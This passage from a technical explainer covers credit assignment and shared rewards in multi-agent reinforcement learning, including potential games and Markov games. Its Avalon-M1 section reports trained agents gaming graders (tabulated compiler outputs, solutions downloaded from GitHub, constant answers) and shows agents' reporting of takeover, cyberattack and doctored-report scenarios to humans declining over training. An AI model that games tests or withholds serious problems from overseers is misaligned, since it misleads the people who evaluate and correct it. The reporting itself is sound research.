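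This is good evidence that less noise helps in a larger team, but it is only weak evidence about interaction. The nine-agent router picked answers at random, so an agent could improve the system only by becoming more accurate itself. Random picking also removed the bias of winner-take-all and avoided dividing by very small probabilities when estimating each agent's contribution. With this router, the contribution signal beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.071$).

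The evidence that the bias matters in training comes from eight much smaller simulated systems. In these systems, the router did respond to the answers, and Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the expected reward exactly. Training with winner-take-all led to a lower expected reward than training with the shared reward in all eight. On average, winner-take-all achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 99% for the shared reward.

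## Is one shared reward enough to train a large team?

In Ben-Gal and Tong's nine-agent teams, agents learned better from estimates of their individual contributions than from the shared reward. But these estimates take extra computation and can be wrong, so it matters whether a shared reward stops working in a large team or only slows learning. Some researchers argue that a shared reward becomes uninformative as the team grows, while others have trained capable teams with only a shared reward.

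### Why a shared signal fades

A few teammates can make a task easier to learn. Suppose parcels lie behind a gate that one robot must hold open, and that robot can't collect any parcels while it does. With an individual reward, the robot gets nothing for holding the gate. With a shared reward, it earns a reward whenever a teammate collects a parcel. If each teammate independently collects a parcel at a given step with probability 0.3, the probability that at least one does so is 0.3 with one teammate and 0.66 with three. The robot therefore learns sooner that holding the gate is useful.

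As the team grows further, each robot's choice matters less. Robot 1's decision to hold the gate makes a difference only when no teammate is holding it. If each teammate holds it 30% of the time, the probability of this is 0.7 with one teammate and 0.04 with nine.

An agent's teammates also add noise to the shared reward, as with the hundred robots at fifty walls. If teammates act independently, the variance of this noise is proportional to their number, so an agent with 100 teammates needs about 100 times as many runs as an agent with one to detect the same improvement. Rewarding the team's average instead of its total doesn't help, because it shrinks the improvement and the noise by the same factor.

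Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, makes a similar argument about run length for teams of language models. An orchestration trace records a run's events, such as starting a sub-agent, sending a message, calling a tool or combining results. If every event gets equal credit for one final reward, the effect of any single event becomes harder to tell from noise as the trace grows. Zhang offers this as an informal observation and does not specify the exact rate.

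Neither argument shows that a shared reward must fail. It stays aligned at any team size, so the average update is still in the right direction, and a designer can reduce the noise by averaging over more runs.

### Avalon-M1: nine agents and one signal

Early evidence that a shared reward can be enough came from the video game StarCraft. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) recount in *Avalon-M1* that PPO, a common policy-gradient method, used only the team's reward there and matched methods built for credit assignment. They then tried the same approach on language models.

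The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. One copy acts as chief executive. It receives the task, writes a plan and can hire up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a tester. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their context, which consists of their role description, messages and work so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read the others' full working record.

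Training consisted of 200 updates on 147 environments, including software projects, financial trading, science and games. The model made 16 separate runs at each task. Let $R_i$ be the total reward of run $i$, summed over all its agents, and let $\bar R$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation over the 16 runs. Every token (word fragment) that any agent wrote in run $i$ then received the same signal, called an advantage:

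$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

If a team passes 70 tests when the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, every token gets +1, including those of a specialist who contributed nothing. (A few environments about growing wealth used a different formula that penalises ruin more heavily.)

A shared reward alone gives a team no reason to work in parallel, because slow and fast runs with the same result earn the same reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each run at a time limit and counted only the reward earned by then. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalised runs that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the model's large teams are not evidence that the extra specialists were useful.

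They dealt with the noise mostly by using many runs per update, starting with 200 groups of 16 and later using up to 900 groups, or 14,400 runs. They considered even this a small number for such a noisy signal.

After training, a team with eight specialists scored 39.0% on IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a set of olympiad-level proof problems, against 23.8% for the same model alone. It beat the lone agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average difference over all 16 was 3.6 points. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

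| Benchmark | One agent | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 8 specialists | One agent, as many tokens as 8 specialists | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
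| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Eight specialists did not help on coding, and on proofs they did worse than four. The last two columns show how much of the gain depends on teamwork. In one, a lone agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, which recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team had won. In the other, eight agents worked without communicating and another copy of the model picked one answer. The team beat this second setup by less than a point on average over 14 benchmarks.

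The team saved time. Its calculated finishing time, assuming a fixed writing speed, was about a third of that for the lone agent with the same number of tokens, and under 60% of that for the separate attempts.

Training seems to have taught the model to use a team, even though no agent received individual credit. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, did worse with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, though Zarov and colleagues note that it may simply have struggled with the unfamiliar tools. Avalon's teams also divided their work differently after training. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

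Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model with individual credit, or a single-agent model with the same amount of computation. Their results show that a shared reward can train a useful team of nine, but they do not rule out that individual credit would have improved it.

### What else the shared reward reinforced

If one specialist finds a way to cheat the grader, a shared advantage reinforces every token in the run, including those of teammates who knew nothing about it. Zarov and colleagues audited the training runs every one to three days and made 305 fixes to 114 environments. In 60 environments, the feedback revealed some form of the reference answer. One team, asked to write a server in Rust, wrote a Rust program that launched a Python server. In a task to build a C compiler, an agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table.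 This scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

Agents often found another way to cheat when one was blocked. After the auditors removed the solutions from the stored history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded them from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Some graders rewarded a constant answer. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score. For tasks that involve telling valid inputs from invalid ones, one remedy was to score

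$$J = (\text{share of valid inputs accepted}) + (\text{share of invalid inputs rejected}) - 1$$

Rejecting everything now scores $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and tossing a coin also scores 0 on average. Single agents exploit faulty graders too, and the audit did not compare them with teams, so it is not evidence that teams cheat more often.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would tell humans about serious problems. They ran three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training. In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. In the third, a company asked engineers to sign a doctored safety report.

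| Scenario | Harmful action | Reported to humans at update 50 | Reported to humans at update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Never | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Cyberattack | Never | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Doctored safety report | At most 1% of engineers signed | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |

Reporting in the first two scenarios fell sharply by update 150 and stayed low. In the third, it fell to between 36% and 38%, recovered to 68% at update 190, then declined again. The net change over training in that scenario was not statistically significant. Agents still mostly recognised the problems. In the takeover scenario, around nine in ten agents considered in their reasoning removing the committee's control, but none did.

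Agents may have reported less because nothing in training rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the team. Zarov and colleagues stress that their experiments don't isolate the cause. They had no single-agent model trained on the same tasks for comparison, so the decline could come from long reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with the shared reward. They also cite work in which single agents reported less as tasks became more complex.

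The shared reward also did not make the agents more cooperative in general. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that needed six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but their reasoning did not become more selfish.

### Estimating credit from the same runs

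Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate individual credit without asking for any extra rewards. They consider agents that act in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier ones did, and share one reward. Their method fits a simple model to a batch of finished runs, with one term for each agent's action:

$$\hat f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_k \hat\varphi_k(a_k)$$

An agent's credit is the expected reward given its action, minus the expected reward just before it acted. The terms for earlier agents cancel, which leaves

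$$\hat\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_k] \;+\; \sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_k] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j]\big)$$

where every expectation takes the earlier agents' actions as given. The first part is the direct effect of the action. The sum is its effect through the choices of later agents. To estimate the sum, the method samples how later agents would continue and scores those continuations with the fitted model. This extends the Aristocrat utility to agents that act in sequence.

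Suppose a planner writes terse and detailed plans equally often, and the fitted terms are 0.2 for a terse plan and 0.1 for a detailed one. A coder writes sound code, which adds 0.6 to the reward, with probability 0.5 after a terse plan and 0.9 after a detailed one. Measured against the average over both kinds of plan, the direct effect of a detailed plan is $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$, and its effect through the coder is $0.6 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 0.12$. The detailed plan's total credit is therefore 0.07, so the planner learns to write detailed plans.

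Deshmukh and colleagues compared learning methods on artificial games with known rewards, at the same number of reward evaluations. The table gives the normalised regret, or how far the team fell short of the best possible reward during learning:

| Agents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

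The shared reward worked better with two agents, and COSAC worked better with six or more. But the shared reward did only slightly worse with ten agents than with two, so it was still useful at that size. COSAC's more accurate credit improved learning only modestly. With 16 agents, the squared error of its credit was one-thirtieth that of the shared signal, but with ten agents its regret was only 18% lower.

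Individual credit based on a poor model of the reward can be worse than no individual credit. In another game, two agents each chose from four numbered actions and earned 1 if their numbers were both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. A sum of separate terms can't describe this reward, just as it can't describe the two doors. COSAC's regret was 0.144 with separate terms, worse than 0.104 with the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered it to 0.084. This required 16 extra terms for two agents, but ten agents with four actions each would need 720.

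With language models, the gains were mostly in learning speed. Deshmukh and colleagues trained teams of four small models to write short Python programs, with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser. The average reward over training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward ($p = 0.051$), but the final reward was the same in 22 of 30 paired runs. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the difference. COSAC also used a learning rate four times its default to make up for its smaller signals, which complicates the comparison.

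### Re-running the record

The most direct way to find out what a message was worth is to replace it and see what happens. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that this is possible for a team that communicates only in recorded text. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. Return to the point in a recorded run just before an agent wrote its message.
2. Sample several alternative messages from that agent.
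3. Let the rest of the team finish the run several times from each alternative.
4. Take the average reward for each alternative and subtract the average for the others.

The result is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool outputs, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. Random elements must be either recorded or sampled again. If something missing from the record affects the run, such as a change to an outside website, the result is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

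With $m$ alternatives, $B$ continuations in total and a variance of $\sigma^2$ in the final reward for a given message, the variance of one credit estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 m}{B} + \frac{\sigma^2 m}{B(m-1)} = \frac{\sigma^2 m^2}{B(m-1)}$$

The first term on the left comes from the alternative itself and the second from the average of the other alternatives. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance is $\sigma^2/3$, whatever the size of the team. Chen and colleagues measured variances between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value on six workflows with two to ten agent turns.

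The credit can still become useless as the team grows. Its reliability was tested by splitting the continuations in half and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message in a chain, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Most of this fall came from a weaker signal. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's alternatives hardly differed in value.

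Where there was something to rank, re-running gave much better rankings than prediction. With two agents, the ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking from 16, close to the 0.73 correlation between two rankings from 16. A critic trained on the same runs reached a correlation of 0.29.

Chen and colleagues then trained a team of two agents, a planner and a solver, on mathematics problems with eight runs per problem. C3 reached 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a shared signal and 69.3% for a centralised critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and the shared signal both reached 93.4%. The MATH500 result is the clearest training gain from individual credit here, though the team had only two agents.

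Deshmukh and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested C3 on their artificial games. Its regret was 0.244 with two agents and 0.273 with ten, more than twice that of the shared reward. Each counterfactual used reward evaluations, leaving fewer for updating the policy. Re-running saved messages in Chen and colleagues' training because two plans with four solutions each need only 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs need 16. The saving disappears in a longer chain. With ten agents, judging every message by four alternatives and four continuations takes about 760 messages per problem, compared with 10 for a single run.

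### What published methods use

Zhang's survey covers 84 works up to May 2026. Zhang chose them for their relevance, so the counts don't measure how common each method is in the field. Of the 51 entries labeled by reward type, 15 use a hybrid, 10 use a shared reward, and 7 use a reward for orchestration, such as one for how much parallel work speeds up the task. Only 4 use purely individual rewards.

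Sharing the reward doesn't settle how to assign credit, and nine of the ten shared-reward entries use agent-level signals. Across the whole collection, 23 entries use agent-level signals, 10 use role-level signals and 8 use orchestrator-level signals. Only 2 use message-level signals, and C3 is the only one that estimates a message's credit by counterfactuals. Some developers avoid the problem. Kimi K2.5's developers, for example, trained the orchestrator and froze its sub-agents.

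Zhang also describes a trade-off between rewards and credit. A designer who rewards intermediate steps has less need to work out who deserves credit for the final outcome. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, take this route. Their agents each see part of a table of ratings and have to find the best option together. A message earns more the more it reduces the team's surprisal,

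$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(\text{correct option} \mid \text{what agent } i \text{ knows})$$

A true rating that raises the probability of the correct option from ¼ to ½ for each of two listeners is worth two bits, before adjustments, and nothing if they already knew it. Training on tables of ratings with this reward improved three small models on all seven new collaboration tasks, and their total scores were higher than with a reward for the final outcome alone. But the designer can use such a reward only where the value of each fact can be computed, which is why the training used these tables.

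### When is the shared reward enough?

Much depends on whether the agents share their weights. Suppose $n$ agents do the same kind of job and use one set of weights. Each run then provides $n$ updates to those weights, and the useful parts of the updates point the same way, so they add up to $n$ times as much. The noise in the updates partly cancels, so adding them multiplies it by only $\sqrt n$. The shared reward has already multiplied it by about $\sqrt n$, however, which makes the ratio

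$$\frac{n \times \text{signal}}{\sqrt n \times \sqrt n \times \text{noise}} = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}$$

When agents share both weights and a reward, a run with 100 agents provides about as much learning signal as a run with one. With separate weights it would provide about a hundredth as much, and with shared weights and perfect individual credit about 100 times as much. So sharing weights can keep the signal from weakening as the team grows, but the team still needs more runs than it would with individual credit. Sharing weights helps less as the agents' jobs become more different, because what helps a planner may not help a tester.

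This may explain part of the disagreement. The StarCraft and Avalon agents shared their weights, while Ben-Gal and Tong's agents and COSAC's coding team had separate ones. No experiment has compared the two kinds of signal in a large team, first with shared weights and then with separate ones, so the explanation is untested.

Team size affects training mainly through how much noise teammates add to the shared reward and how much one agent's choice changes it. Better credit assignment can remove the noise, but it can't help an agent whose choice makes almost no difference, like the first agent in the ten-agent chain.

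The choice of method then depends on which computation is least demanding. If runs take little compute, averaging over more of them is the simplest remedy. If reward evaluations take a lot, a fitted model such as COSAC's gets more information from each one, provided it includes the interactions that matter. Re-running suits short chains with a complete text record. It would be hard to use on Avalon's teams, whose agents change shared files for hours against a deadline, because the designer would have to restore the files and the clock as well as the messages. Those teams had at most nine agents, and Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the shared signal alone would be enough for hundreds.

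## What happens when each agent keeps its own reward?

A shared reward gets noisier as the team grows, so a designer may prefer to give each agent its own reward. The simplest way is to copy one that already works for a single agent. In the example of the two doors, this failed because the copied reward left out collisions, but copying can also fail when the reward accounts for the other agents.

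### Copying a reward that works for one agent

Suppose agents send work to a server that slows down as its total load approaches 12. An agent that sends load $x$ earns

$$x\,(12 - \text{total load})$$

where the bracket is the server's speed. A lone agent earns $x(12 - x)$. This is highest at $x = 6$, where the agent earns 36.

A second agent now arrives with the same reward. Agent 1 earns $x_1(12 - x_1 - x_2)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives its best response:

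$$12 - 2x_1 - x_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_1 = \frac{12 - x_2}{2}$$

Agent 2's best response has the same form, and both conditions hold only when each agent sends 4. The server's speed is then 4, so each agent earns 16 and the pair earns 32. Together they could earn 36 by sending 3 each, but that isn't an equilibrium, because if agent 2 sends 3, agent 1 earns 18 by also sending 3 and 20.25 by sending 4.5.

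With $n$ agents the condition becomes $12 - (n+1)x = 0$, so each sends $12/(n+1)$. The server's speed is also $12/(n+1)$, and together the agents earn

$$n \left(\frac{12}{n+1}\right)^2 = \frac{144\,n}{(n+1)^2}$$

| Agents | Load from each | Total load | Reward for each | Group's total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 36 |
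| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 36 |

Every agent optimises its reward correctly in every row. The loss arises because an agent that adds load considers how much it slows its own work, but not everyone else's.

Game theorists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. Here it is $(n+1)^2/4n$, which is 1.125 for two agents and 3.27 for eleven, and it grows without limit as agents are added. In road networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3 for large numbers of drivers. Garrido-Merchán gives an example that reaches 4/3, in which drivers choose between a road that always takes 1 hour and one that takes as many hours as the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it, while an even split would average 45 minutes. Garrido-Merchán advises computing the price of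 anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm, since better training can't remove a loss that comes from the equilibrium.

### Game potentials

The two agents at the server do at least settle down. To see why, consider the function

$$\Phi(x_1, x_2) = 12(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_1 x_2$$

If agent 1 changes its load, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as agent 1's reward, because the terms of $\Phi$ that contain $x_1$ are agent 1's reward. The same is true for agent 2. A function like this is a game potential. In general it satisfies, for every agent $i$ and all actions,

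$$\Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) = R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i', a_{-i})$$

A game that has one is a potential game. Whenever an agent changes its action to earn more, $\Phi$ rises. With finitely many actions, agents that improve one at a time must therefore stop, and they stop at a deterministic Nash equilibrium. At the server, suppose agent 1 is sending 6 when agent 2 arrives, and they then take turns to play their best responses:

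| Loads | Group's total | Game potential |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 and 3 | 27 | 45 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 33.75 | 47.25 |
| 4.5 and 3.75 | 30.94 | 47.81 |
| approaching 4 and 4 | 32 | 48 |

The game potential rises at every step, while the group's total goes up and down and ends lower than it began. The two functions are almost the same. The group's total is

$$12(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 2x_1 x_2$$

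so the only difference is the 2 in the last term. That term is the slowdown the agents cause each other, and the game potential counts it once instead of twice. Stability and group optimality are therefore separate properties, and a designer has to check both. (Changing the rewards to move the equilibrium is a problem of its own.)

The two properties are closer with a shared reward, because the shared reward is its own game potential. The group's reward is also a game potential for difference rewards. For aligned individual rewards in general, the group's reward is an ordinal game potential, meaning that it rises exactly when the moving agent's reward rises, but not necessarily by the same amount. In all these cases the best joint action is an equilibrium, though agents may stop at a worse one, as in the climbing game.

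Play may not settle if agents move at the same time, as with the robots that kept switching doors together. If three agents at the server all start at 0 and respond simultaneously, each sends 6 and earns −36, so they all go back to 0 and the cycle repeats.

Many games have no game potential. If a game has a potential $\Phi$ and agents change their actions one at a time until they are back where they started, $\Phi$ returns to its old value, so the movers' gains must add up to zero. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The loser can always gain 2 by turning its coin over. After four such turns both coins are back where they began, but the gains add up to 8, so matching pennies has no game potential.

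### Potential games with several states

Leonardos and colleagues extend the idea to Markov games by replacing actions with policies and rewards with values. A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi_s$ for each starting state $s$ such that, for every agent and all policies,

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s)$$

Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can have a potential in every state but none overall, so checking each state separately is not enough. In their example, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives nothing, whatever they choose. In state 1, the rewards are reversed. The state stays the same if their choices match and switches otherwise.

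No choice affects the immediate reward, so a constant serves as the game potential in each state. But A wants to be in state 0 and B wants to be in state 1, so in state 0 A wants the choices to match and B wants them to differ. This is matching pennies again. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and both agents toss coins whenever they are in state 1. Starting from state 0, their values are:

| Choices in state 0 | A's value | B's value |
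|---|---|---|
| Match | 20 | 0 |
| Differ | 7.59 | 12.41 |

B can gain 12.41 by changing its choice when the two choices match, and A can gain the same amount by changing its choice when they differ. After four such changes, both policies are back where they began, but the gains total 49.7, so there is no game potential over policies.

The reason lies in a part of the reward that is harmless in a single decision. In any potential game, each agent's reward splits into a common part and a part the agent can't influence:

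$$R_i(a) = \phi(a) + d_i(a_{-i})$$

Agent $i$ can ignore $d_i$ when there is only one state, but with several states, its actions may affect which ones occur, and $d_i$ may be larger in some than in others. In the example, the common part is zero, and A's $d_i$ is 2 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, so all the conflict comes from the $d_i$ terms, which cause none when there is only one state.

Opposed interests need not cause conflict, though. Leonardos and colleagues also construct a Markov potential game in which one state is a zero-sum game. Suppose two agents play matching pennies there, and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. In the next state, each agent receives the amount the other has just received, divided by $\gamma$. Discounting cancels the division, so the winner's total is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the loser's is $-1 + 1 = 0$. The agents then move to a state with an ordinary potential game,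 and chance, not their actions, later sends them back, so neither agent has anything to gain in the zero-sum state.

### When does a game potential exist?

If every state is a potential game, Leonardos and colleagues prove that either of these conditions is enough to make the whole a Markov potential game:

- The agents' actions don't affect the transitions.
- No agent can change its own discounted total of the $d_i$ terms in a way that matters to its choice of policy. This holds, for example, if every $d_i$ is the same constant everywhere, or if the agents share a reward.

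The server meets the first condition if its capacity is 12 by day and 8 by night, whatever the agents do. It may meet neither condition if heavy use wears it out, because an agent's load then affects which rewards are available later.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses another condition, which suits robots that each move on their own track. Each agent's actions change only its own part of the state, and when an agent changes its own position and action, its reward changes by the same amount as a function common to all the agents. The rest of its reward depends only on the others' positions and actions, so the agent can't influence it as long as the others don't react to its position.

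These conditions exclude some games in which the agents want much the same thing. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, two agents prefer different ways of coordinating, and one joint action keeps them in the current state while the others end the interaction. How long they stay depends on both policies, and this factor multiplies the $d_i$ terms, so the game has no exact potential, though it does have an ordinal one.

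### Learning in Markov potential games

A Markov potential game always has a deterministic Nash equilibrium. The argument is the same as for a Dec-POMDP, with the game potential in place of the shared reward. Starting from a joint policy that maximises the game potential, we can make each agent's policy deterministic in turn without lowering the game potential. The resulting joint policy still maximises it, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

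The agents can also learn an equilibrium without communicating. Each agent follows the gradient of its own value, and in a Markov potential game that gradient equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to the agent's policy:

$$\nabla_{\pi_i} V_i = \nabla_{\pi_i} \Phi$$

When all the agents take a step at once, they therefore take one step uphill on the same function. Small enough steps avoid the overshooting that caused three agents at the server to cycle. The agents stop making progress only near a point where no agent can do better by slightly changing its policy. Such a point is a Nash equilibrium because, once the other policies are fixed, each agent faces an MDP, and in an MDP, unlike in optimization generally, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal.

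Leonardos and colleagues bound how long this takes. With exact gradients, the agents reach a joint policy from which nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{n\, S\, A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. (The full bound also includes how unevenly policies visit the states and how large $\Phi$ can get.) The number of joint actions doesn't appear. If the agents have to estimate gradients from sampled runs, the order rises to $1/\epsilon^6$. Halving $\epsilon$ then multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 4 for exact gradients.

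In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) reduced the data requirement to order $1/\epsilon^5$ when agents learn from their own runs, and to $1/\epsilon^4$ when a simulator can start from any state. Their results also cover objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting all states equally often.

The theoretical bounds are far too conservative to guide training. Leonardos and colleagues tested policy gradient with eight agents that each choose one of four places and earn more when more agents choose the same place. If more than four gather in one place, all eight move to a state with much lower rewards, which they can leave only by spreading out two to a place. In all ten runs where the agents shared a learning rate of 0.0001, they reached the expected equilibrium, with four agents at each of the two best places. The theory requires a rate of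 about 0.00000001. At a rate of 0.001, the agents no longer converged reliably.

None of this shows how good the equilibrium is. Two agents using policy gradient at the server would learn to send 4 each and earn 32. Leonardos and colleagues left open how far the price of anarchy can be bounded in Markov potential games.

### How restrictive is the condition?

Researchers disagree about how broad the class is. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which applies these games to human oversight of an AI agent, calls it broad. Its main example is teams with a shared reward, and it also lists Markov congestion games, in which agents compete for resources and their resource use affects the next state. Barakat and colleagues call the condition rigid when rewards aren't shared because of its requirements on the transitions. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), on traffic, also says that assuming that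 agents' actions don't affect transitions is too restrictive for most applications.

The evidence favours the narrower view. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, point to a lack of real-world examples that anyone can prove are Markov potential games, and to the difficulty of checking a given game. They treat Markov congestion games as only close to the class, and measure how close a game is by the smallest $\alpha$ for which some function $\Phi$ satisfies

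$$\left|\,\big(V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s)\big) - \big(\Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})\big)\right| \le \alpha$$

for every agent, state and choice of policies. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such an $\alpha$, and it is zero for a Markov potential game. If a joint policy maximises $\Phi$ from every state, no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by leaving it.

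This is useful only if $\alpha$ is small. In the game where A and B prefer different states, four changes of policy had gains of 12.41 each, but their combined effect on $\Phi$ would have to be zero. At least one of the four errors must therefore be 12.41 or more, so $\alpha$ must be too. The agents' values lie between 0 and 20, so a guarantee that nobody can gain more than $\alpha$ is very weak.

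The approach works better for games that are nearly cooperative. If each agent's reward differs slightly from a team reward, Guo and colleagues' bound on $\alpha$ is proportional to the size of the differences. For Markov congestion games, the bound grows with the number of states, the number of resources, and how strongly usage affects the transitions. It falls as the number of agents, $n$, rises, but part of that fall is a change of scale, because each agent's reward in their model is also proportional to $1/n$. Guo and colleagues also give a method for computing tighter values of $\alpha$, but *Markov Population Potential Game* notes that the condition is hard to verify because the values depend on complex rewards and transitions.

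### Markov games without a game potential

Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions still has a stationary equilibrium. But its equilibria may differ in value, so a planner can't simply work backwards as in an MDP, where a single number can summarize everything that follows a decision.

Suppose two robots at the two doors earn nothing if they collide. If robot 1 gets the left door, it earns 2 and robot 2 earns 1, and if robot 2 gets the left door, the rewards are reversed. This single decision has three equilibria, worth 2, 1 and ⅔ to robot 1. Now suppose robot 1 could instead leave beforehand and earn 1.5. It should go to the doors if it expects the equilibrium worth 2, and leave if it expects either of the others.

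One could fix a rule for selecting an equilibrium in each state and then work backwards as usual. All the agents would have to use the same rule, and Garrido-Merchán points out that the calculation may still not converge. In an MDP, each round of updates brings any two sets of value estimates closer together, but this can fail when the value of a selected equilibrium replaces the maximum.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that the problem goes deeper. In their example, which we can picture as two players passing a token, only the player with the token acts. That player either keeps it or sends it to the other. The discount factor is ¾, and the rewards are:

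| Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

A player that keeps the token for ever earns $1/(1 - ¾) = 4$. Comparing this with always sending gives each player's best response:

| The other player's policy | Value of always keeping | Value of always sending | Best response |
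|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 5.14 | Player 2 sends |
| Player 2 sends | 4 | 0 | Player 1 keeps |
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 0 | Player 2 keeps |
| Player 2 keeps | 4 | 9 | Player 1 sends |

The best responses form a cycle, so there is no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The players take turns and see everything, unlike in rock, paper, scissors, but any stationary equilibrium still requires randomising.

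In the only stationary equilibrium, each player is indifferent between its two actions. Player 1 earns 4 by keeping, so it must also earn 4 by sending. This requires $¾\,V_1(2) = 4$, where $V_1(2)$ is player 1's value when player 2 has the token, so $V_1(2) = 5.33$. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, then

$$V_1(2) = (1-q)(3 + ¾ \times 5.33) + q\,(0 + ¾ \times 4) = 7 - 4q$$

and $q = 5/12$. The same reasoning for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability ⅔.

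### Why action values are not enough

In an MDP, an agent that knows the optimal action values can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value. At the equilibrium of the token game, each player's two actions have the same value, 4, so a player can't work out from the action values how often to choose each one.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no cleverer way of reading the action values can help in such games, because another game always has the same action values and a different equilibrium. For the token game, we can build one by raising player 1's reward for sending from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when player 2 keeps from 3 to 3.25. Player 2 must now send with probability ½ instead of 5/12, and $V_1(2)$ falls from 5.33 to 5. Player 1's action values stay the same:

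| Action | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | $1 + ¾ \times 4 = 4$ | $1 + ¾ \times 4 = 4$ |
| Player 1 sends | $0 + ¾ \times 5.33 = 4$ | $0.25 + ¾ \times 5 = 4$ |
| Player 2 keeps | $3 + ¾ \times 5.33 = 7$ | $3.25 + ¾ \times 5 = 7$ |
| Player 2 sends | $0 + ¾ \times 4 = 3$ | $0 + ¾ \times 4 = 3$ |

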